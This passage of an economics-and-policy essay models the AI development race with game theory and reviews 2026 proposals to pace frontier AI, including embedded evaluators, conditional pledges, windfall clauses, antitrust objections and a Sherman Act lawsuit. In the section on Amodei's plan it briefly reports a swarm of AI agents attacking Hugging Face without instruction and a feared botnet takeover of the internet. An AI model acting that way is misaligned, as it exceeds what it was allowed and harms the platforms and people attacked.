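where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that binds all three faces a hurdle of only 0.25%, because delay then costs nobody their place.

In this illustration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. The labs lose only their business in a catastrophe, so this difference doesn't depend on any of them caring about lives.

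If each lab fully counted the danger its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. If the labs stopped gaining from a head start but still counted only their share of the danger, the risk would fall to 12%. Persuading developers to take the shared loss seriously would help a great deal, but on these numbers competition would still keep the risk well above the level they would choose together.

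Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the numbers are not forecasts. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the contest would account for 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, instead of 65%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

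### Why a warning may not stop the race

Firms that race because they are unsure of the danger might stop if they had good evidence of it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives two reasons to doubt this. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

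The labs wait for stronger evidence than they should because they fear falling behind. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety project costs 5 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs the lab 100. A lab without rivals should act once the danger exceeds 5%. But if the project would also delay the lab and lose it business worth 20 to a competitor, the lab waits until the danger exceeds 25%. If the evidence points to a 15% danger, neither lab acts, although both would gain if both did, since neither would lose business to the other. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap", after the term for systems whose response lags behind the force acting on them.

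Sharing the evidence may not help, because a competitor's warning could be a trick to slow its rivals down. A lab can mislead without inventing anything by showing only its most alarming results. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the lab ran a single test and it flagged the model, the rival should raise its estimate to 50%. If the rival assumes the lab ran five independent tests and showed only one that flagged the model, it should raise its estimate to just 21%.

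According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently. This puts the lab furthest ahead in a difficult position, because it will often be the first to see a new danger, before anyone else has a model on which to reproduce the result.

### Investors and faith in one's own safety

Investors can add to the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI and that about a third of American wealth is tied to the same shares. These figures suggest that many people could lose money from a pause, but they describe markets in general and don't show how any developer's own backers would respond.

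Suppose that in the two-firm example, a firm that holds also loses funding worth 15. The gain from racing then rises by 15 whether its rival holds or races, so the firm's own stake must be almost 590 for it to hold when its rival is cautious, and 1,225 when its rival races. An agreement between the firms would not necessarily remove this pressure, because investors who have paid for fast growth may be as unhappy with two slow companies as with one. But an investor who owns shares in every leading developer has little reason to care which one wins.

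Optimism about one's own safety can do more damage, because it changes the effect of fear. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, an AI built in a race has an 85% chance of being safe. Suppose each side accepts this figure for its rival but puts its own AI at 95%. If a catastrophe costs three times what a safe win is worth, each side now values racing alone at 0.66 instead of 0.33. That is more than the 0.50 from a joint pause, so the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

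Once its rival is racing, a developer that believes it is the safer of the two no longer has reason to pause out of fear of catastrophe. If it pauses, it estimates a 12% chance of catastrophe, because its less careful rival will probably win. If it races too, its estimate falls to 10%, because it might win instead. The more it fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race. But both developers can reason this way, and they cannot both be the safer one. If each actually has only an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, the true risk when both race is 15%.

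Anthropic's argument that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up has the same form. It may be correct for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but a careless company that believes it is more careful would find it equally convincing.

### Few leaders, watchful rivals and a comfortable lead

The case for racing is weaker when there are few leaders. In Gan's illustration, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while adding a fourth raises it to 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if everyone's pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

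The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows a little. In the same model, with N labs, rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. With two labs the multiple is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the multiple is 3, and with five it is 15. Even when rivals respond to a larger slowdown by slowing too, they slow by less than the first lab did, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

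*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of two firms that watch each other continuously. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which are all they care about. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for society's losses would make restraint easier.

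Suppose that profits grow by 6% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing down to match it cuts their growth to 3%. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms prefer the slower pace once that risk exceeds about 3% a year. Whether each firm keeps to that pace depends on how much it could earn by getting ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what the firms expect of each other. Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing, but racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

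Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues do. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so pacing is harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do, so it can use information only to decide whether to gamble. Developers today release models repeatedly and watch each other's releases, which is closer to the newer model. But much of their most advanced work remains private, and there are more than two developers.

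A firm with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety without losing first place. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. At e = 1, an AI built with a lead of 0.2 is only 20% likely to be safe, while a lead of 1 gives complete safety. In the pacing outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a leader stops at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up.

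Anthropic seemed to reason similarly in February 2026, when it limited its promise to pause to cases where it has a significant lead. A lead large enough to allow a pause may not last. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear China will take the lead if they slow down alone, and that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. A leader also has to know roughly how far ahead it is before it can safely slow down, and its rivals have good reasons to hide this information.

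## The view that agreements can make restraint pay

If the firms in the two-firm example have only profit at stake, both race and get 43 each, although each would get 49 if both held. An agreement to hold could gain each firm the other 6. Askell and colleagues call such a gain the cooperation surplus, and argue that companies should be willing to pay for cooperation as long as it costs less than the surplus. The cooperation they have in mind is a minimum level of safety that every company meets while still competing over research and products.

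Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI, so an agreement would have to provide more of the incentive for safety.

### Five conditions for cooperation

A firm that doesn't know what its rival will do has to compare two averages. If p is the chance that the rival holds, holding is the better choice when

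p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is the firm's payoff if both hold, b if it holds alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. Each of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues identify changes one of these letters. When each firm's own stake is 600, a is 37, b is −51, c is 21 and d is −41, and a firm has to be about 38% confident that its rival will hold.

**High trust** raises p. A firm that puts the chance at 30% expects −24.6 from holding and −22.4 from racing, so it races. At 50% it expects −7 from holding and −10 from racing, so it holds. Firms can build trust by showing each other what they are doing. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust, like trust, reinforces itself, and that a little forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from ending cooperation.

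**Shared upside** raises a, the payoff for joint restraint. If a government offers contracts worth 5 to each firm on the condition that both hold, that payoff rises to 42 and the confidence a firm needs falls to 32%.

**Low exposure** raises b, the payoff of a firm that holds while its rival races. A fund that paid such a firm 5 would lower the required confidence to 24%. Hiring can have a similar effect, because a cautious company that attracts better staff loses less by being cautious alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

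**Low advantage** reduces c, the payoff for racing alone. A fine of 5 on a lone racer lowers the required confidence to 32%. This condition is harder to meet when the leaders are close together.

**Shared downside** reduces d. If a public backlash cost each firm 5 whenever both raced, 24% confidence would be enough.

Changing b or d by the same 5 has a larger effect, because a firm loses only 10 by holding against a racing rival, compared with 16 by racing against a holding rival.

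All of these are expected payoffs, so Askell and colleagues suggest that correcting a firm's false belief can sometimes have the same effect as a subsidy or a fine. For example, a firm might overestimate how much its rivals would gain from breaking a deal.

When firms have no stake of their own, trust alone achieves nothing, because racing brings more whatever the rival does. Reducing exposure alone can backfire. If a fund paid 40 to a firm that held while its rival raced, that firm would get 49 instead of 9, more than the 43 from joining the race. But racing while the rival held would still bring 81, compared with 49 if both held. Each firm would want the other to be the careful one, and the more it trusted its rival to hold, the more reason it would have to race, an exception that Askell and colleagues note. A deal that compensates cautious firms therefore also has to make racing alone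 less profitable.

### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge protects a firm from holding alone. The firm promises to hold if its rival makes the same promise, and otherwise it keeps racing. A firm with no stake of its own gets 49 if both firms sign and 43 otherwise. If both keep their word, signing can't leave the firm worse off than refusing, whereas an unconditional promise could leave it with 9.

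Some developers have said they would hold back if others did. Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is weaker than a promise, and each company may be waiting for another to move first.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a project that came close to AGI first is also conditional. The wording quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) requires the project to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so OpenAI could keep competing by denying that any rival met both conditions.

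*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, a trigger that outsiders could check more easily. In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In a stricter one, they agree beforehand when to pause. They could also share a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Only this version would bind developers that hadn't agreed to take part.

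A conditional pledge does not stop cheating. A firm that signs, waits for its rival to slow down and then races still gets 81.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study promises backed by a penalty. In their model, pairs of teams from a population of 100 compete to finish an AI system. A team can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and work s times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that tie share it. A team that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

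Two careful teams can each expect half the prize. Two careless teams get there s times as fast, so they earn s times as much for their time, but only if they avoid disaster. If the risk of disaster is r, the pair does better by being careless when (1 − r) × s is greater than 1. With s = 1.5, the value Han and colleagues use in their illustrations, this means a risk below 33%. Above 33%, the teams would do better if both were careful, but a careless team can beat a careful one to the whole prize, so carelessness still spreads at risks up to about 78%.

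Punishing every careless team would help when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, it would slow work that is worth the risk in the model. To tell the two situations apart, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it usually doesn't.

Han and colleagues instead let each pair of teams promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks it, either its partner or an outside body such as the European Union punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some speed. A team that refuses to promise escapes punishment, but it cannot exploit the caution of teams that would have kept a mutual promise, because they also skip precautions when competing with it.

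Teams tend to copy whatever strategy earns more and occasionally try something different. Han and colleagues find that, over time, voluntary commitments with either kind of penalty produce socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk. In the range where the teams' private and common interests conflict, these commitments also produce more safety than punishment without prior commitments.

The same approach works in the two-firm example. A firm with no stake of its own gains 32 by breaking a conditional pledge it has signed, so a penalty above 32 is enough to deter it. If it refuses to sign, it faces no penalty, but it gets 43 instead of 49 because its rival races as well. Nobody therefore needs authority over a firm that never agreed. But weak checking quickly makes the penalty impractical. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 64, and if they catch a quarter,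 it has to exceed 128, which is more than the whole prize.

The model leaves out harm to others, which matters most for shared catastrophic risk. In the model, a careless team that causes a disaster loses its winnings, but its rivals and the public are unharmed. That is why a risk of up to 33% can count as socially beneficial. If a disaster could kill bystanders, few people would want careless teams to be free to opt out, even at a much lower risk.

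### Sharing the prize

A deal can also make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits it makes from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that firms would often benefit from joining one, and would join more often when the competition was more dangerous.

Suppose the two firms each put a fraction t of their winnings into a pool and divide it equally. A firm that races alone wins 90 and ends up with 90 − 40t, while its rival ends up with 10 + 40t. After allowing for the 10% risk of catastrophe, the payoff for racing alone falls by 36t and the payoff for holding alone rises by 36t. The share the firms must pool depends on their own stake:

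| Each firm's own stake | Share to pool so that holding is best if the rival holds | Share to pool so that holding is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 94% |
| 300 | 22% | 61% |
| 600 | none | 28% |

Firms that fear only lost profit must share almost all of their winnings to turn the situation into an assurance game. With a stake of 300, which was too small to prevent a race by itself, sharing less than a quarter is enough. Persuading executives to count their own losses and to share the prize therefore support each other.

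A windfall clause normally sends the money to the public instead of to a rival. Suppose two firms with no stake of their own agree to donate everything they earn above 50. Racing alone is then worth 45, less than the 49 from joint restraint. But a firm that holds back while its rival races still gets only 9, against 43 if it races too, so it needs to be 89% confident that its rival will hold back. Donations reduce the advantage of racing, but not what a cautious firm stands to lose if its rival races. They do give something to the people who bear most of the risk.

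Unequal firms may need side payments to reach an agreement. Suppose the stronger firm would take 80 of the prize in a joint race. It expects 69 from racing, and the weaker firm expects 17, so the stronger firm would refuse an agreement that gave it 49. Joint restraint produces 98 in total and joint racing 86, so any split that gives the stronger firm between about 71 and 82 of the prize leaves both firms better off than racing. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that cooperation is more likely if the party that would lose from it can be compensated out of the other's gain.

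### When a coalition holds together

With more than two developers, some can agree to restrain themselves while others stay out. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies this test to pollution treaties, which countries can leave because no world government can force them to stay. It finds that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

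A simplified case with ten developers shows why. A developer that restrains itself loses 10 units of value and makes all ten developers, including itself, safer by some amount. Members of the coalition restrain themselves only if, as a group, they gain more from doing so than they lose.

Suppose first that each developer's restraint is worth 1.1 to every developer. With ten members, each gets 11 and loses 10 by holding back, for a net gain of 1. If one leaves, each of the other nine would get only 9.9 and still lose 10, so they stop holding back, and the one that left loses its gain of 1. All ten therefore stay, but together they gain only 10.

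Now suppose each developer's restraint is worth 4 to every developer. If all ten showed restraint, each would gain a net 30, or 300 in total. Three members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, since each gets 12 and gives up 10. A fourth developer would give up 10 to add only 4 to its own safety, so it stays out and gets the 12 without restraining itself. The stable coalition has three members, who gain 2 each, while the seven outsiders gain 12 each. The total is 90 out of a possible 300.

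Because cooperation is so valuable in the second case, a few developers will restrain themselves even if the rest do not, and the rest can rely on this. A pledge that takes effect only if all ten sign can solve this problem only if each developer believes the other nine would abandon the deal if it refused. A developer that refused would then get nothing instead of 30. But nine signatories could still gain 26 each by going ahead without the tenth, and a developer that expects them to do so will refuse and get 36.

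AI differs from pollution in one way that could make a coalition less stable and another that may make it more stable. Outsiders enjoy the added safety and also take customers from the members, so a coalition whose members gain only 2 each could easily collapse. But one reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, as Polborn assumes. Restraint by nine developers would then achieve nothing if the tenth raced, so no developer could race and still benefit from the others' caution. The full coalition would be stable if each member valued the safety more than what it could gain by racing.

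### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they think society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Employees cannot commit their companies to anything, but each company can see from a joint letter that people working for its rivals share the concern.

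By early September, the idea had reached senior management. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had "shared safety bars". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed proposal so far.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

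Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which he calls embedded evaluators, democratic coordination and global coordination.

Embedded evaluators would do the verification. These outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, would work inside each developer with access like an employee's, check whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information,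 but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

This was the only step Anthropic promised to take alone, and Infobae points out that letting others watch is different from slowing down. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a product would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

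Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is fair, but detection can also deter cheating if it lets the other side respond. Suppose that a firm with no stake of its own breaks a joint pledge and that its rival resumes racing as soon as evaluators report the breach. If the payoffs build up evenly over the race, the firm earns at a rate of 81 until it is caught and 43 afterwards. Cheating then earns more than the 49 from keeping the pledge only if it stays hidden for more than about 16% of the race. Evaluators who report quickly could therefore deter much of the cheating without fines, except near the end of the race, when a short head start might decide the outcome.

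Their reports also have to be believable. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that could lose that much money may hesitate to report findings that embarrass its client.

Under democratic coordination, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which is meant to give each a reason to trust the others to show restraint. Some of this would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Chinese developers and any Western company that declined to join would still be free to race, so Amodei considers regulation of every American frontier developer more effective. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s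 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

Global coordination is meant to include the remaining outsiders, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei compares one of them, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to the SALT treaties, which capped the number of nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance.

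Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, so that China cannot catch up while American companies slow down. The New Indian Express compares this to Subversion in the two-state model described earlier, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, and argues that taking away the laggard's chips does not remove its motive to race. The model partly supports this argument. If the leader's chance of winning when both states act alike rises from 88% to 98%, the laggard still races unless C exceeds about 4, up from 3.6. But its chance of winning by racing falls from 38% to less than 10%, so it is much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

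Neither government welcomed the proposal at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, but Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed laws that would require independent audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. This time Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic risks little by slowing down this much, and its rivals get some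 evidence that it would keep to a joint agreement. Askell and colleagues argue that a company should be willing to give something up to provide such evidence, because its rivals are more likely to cooperate if they believe that it will.

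## The view that joint restraint serves the leading firms

A pact to slow down together may protect the companies that sign it as well as the public, and critics of the 2026 pacing proposals focus on the benefit to the companies. These critics disagree about whether AI is dangerous, but they agree that the leading developers could gain from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer. If so, those developers' support for a slowdown is weak evidence that the public needs one.

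### Slower progress as restricted output

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices or limiting how much each sells. Oil producers that together pump less can charge more per barrel. AI developers compete largely on how fast their models improve, so the equivalent agreement is to improve them more slowly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers share a market equally and that AI poses no danger. Each spends 20 a year to keep up with the other, and the resulting improvements are worth 50 a year to customers beyond what they pay. If both developers stop, each keeps its half of the market and saves 20, so both would sign a deal to do so. Together they gain 40 and their customers lose 50, which leaves society as a whole 10 worse off. If the slowdown also spared the public an expected harm of 30, the firms would sign the same deal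 for the same selfish reason, but society would be 20 better off.

Cartels usually fail if newcomers can take their business. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, Meta's freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders halved their speed and Meta kept its own, Meta would catch up in about eight months, unless it depends on copying the leaders and slows down with them. A voluntary pact among the leaders alone therefore protects their lead poorly. They need a rule that also binds the companies behind them, which usually takes a government. This is why many critics worry more about the regulation that Anthropic wants than about the voluntary pact.

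### Requirements that only large firms can afford

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance carrier.

Townhall argues that audits would have a similar effect in AI because they are a fixed cost. If a full set of audits costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $40 million. Legal liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost a large developer more than a small one. Townhall finds it telling that Amodei called for audits in his September essay but did not mention product liability.

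The argument is strongest against rules that apply to every AI company. Amodei wants rules for frontier developers, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model would not have to meet them. The rules would matter to companies trying to reach the frontier, but not all of them would struggle with the cost. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor, but also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, which is enough to pay for auditors. Meta's difficulty would be with rules that require a developer to monitor or withdraw a model after release, because nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

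Leading firms can also gain an advantage by helping to choose the tests. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. The article also describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members get exclusive access to the model Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any public system. Companies outside the consortium miss out on a better product as well as on the safety work.

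### Three attacks on the pacing plan

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman on 13 September 2026 to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow its progress without anyone's permission. He also thought that slowing down would be good business, because both companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and because their customers want reliable models more than powerful ones after the Hugging Face attack. Sacks concluded that a company demanding an antitrust exemption and a new approval process in return for restraint must want something else, because restraint was already good business.

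Joint restraint works if each company does better by holding back, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, where holding back is better only if the other company does the same, each also needs some reason to trust the other. Sacks suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence. But such an agreement between competitors might break competition law, and it would look worse in a duopoly.

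Sacks also questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is independent. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they would give a competitor reason to object if METR were the only evaluator with access to the competitor's offices.

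Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, is more concerned with who writes the rules. In a blog post quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he called the plan the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. He argued that if AI really is the most consequential technology in history, a small group of companies with a shared commercial interest should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has its own commercial reasons to object, but the objection gets stronger as the danger grows, because more people then have a claim to be heard.

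In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption from competition law a "ruse". They think companies can talk about safety without one, and they set out how companies could structure these talks until Washington provides better leadership.

### What American competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court reads it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

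The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. An agreement to slow down collectively looks much riskier than one to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei's embedded evaluators carry little of this risk, because a company can let them in without coordinating with anyone.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants had jointly refused new cases until the city of Washington raised their fees. The Court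 condemned the boycott even though better pay might have meant a better defence. Neither case involved a danger to millions of people, so a court might treat an agreement among AI developers differently, but a developer can't count on that.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers what Holland & Knight calls "only partial protection". Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint ventures that qualify, and companies that notify the government of a venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, rather than the usual triple damages. Congress wrote the law for companies that pool their research, so it suits developers that want to study AI safety together. It is a poor fit for a pacing agreement, in which each company promises to do less research of its own.

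Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the two federal competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones", which were collaborations the agencies would not normally challenge. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued nothing by July.

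The old guidelines would have done little to protect a pacing agreement anyway, because their general safety zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. The same article reports that ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has recommended a limit of 25% for joint research. If Sacks is right about the duopoly, Anthropic and OpenAI together would be far above either limit.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

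On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

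The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. According to Stan, the plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to carry on without one as proof of intent.

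The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding privately to slow down together, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they have no objection to a company that slows down alone, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

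The plaintiffs' case may be weakest on whether there was an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", but in that reply he promised only to admit independent evaluators. He named no speed limit, and sharing an opinion does not amount to making a contract. The plaintiffs have other evidence, including a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had worked with Anthropic and Google for weeks.

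So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the bid to separate (*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

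The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because the plaintiffs rely on statements that could build trust between the companies. In the two-firm example with an own stake of 600, suppose the threat of damages costs each firm an expected 5 whenever both hold back. The payoff for joint restraint falls from 37 to 32, and the confidence each firm needs that its rival will hold back rises from 38% to 48%. If the expected cost were above 16, each firm would do better to race whatever its rival did.

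### Whether developers need a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much the law restricts their cooperation on safety. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

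Part of the disagreement is about what the companies want to do. Lehane is probably right about ordinary safety talks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that competitors could share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this precedent doesn't necessarily cover coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases, where Amodei's caution makes more sense. By October, some companies had gone well beyond his request. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

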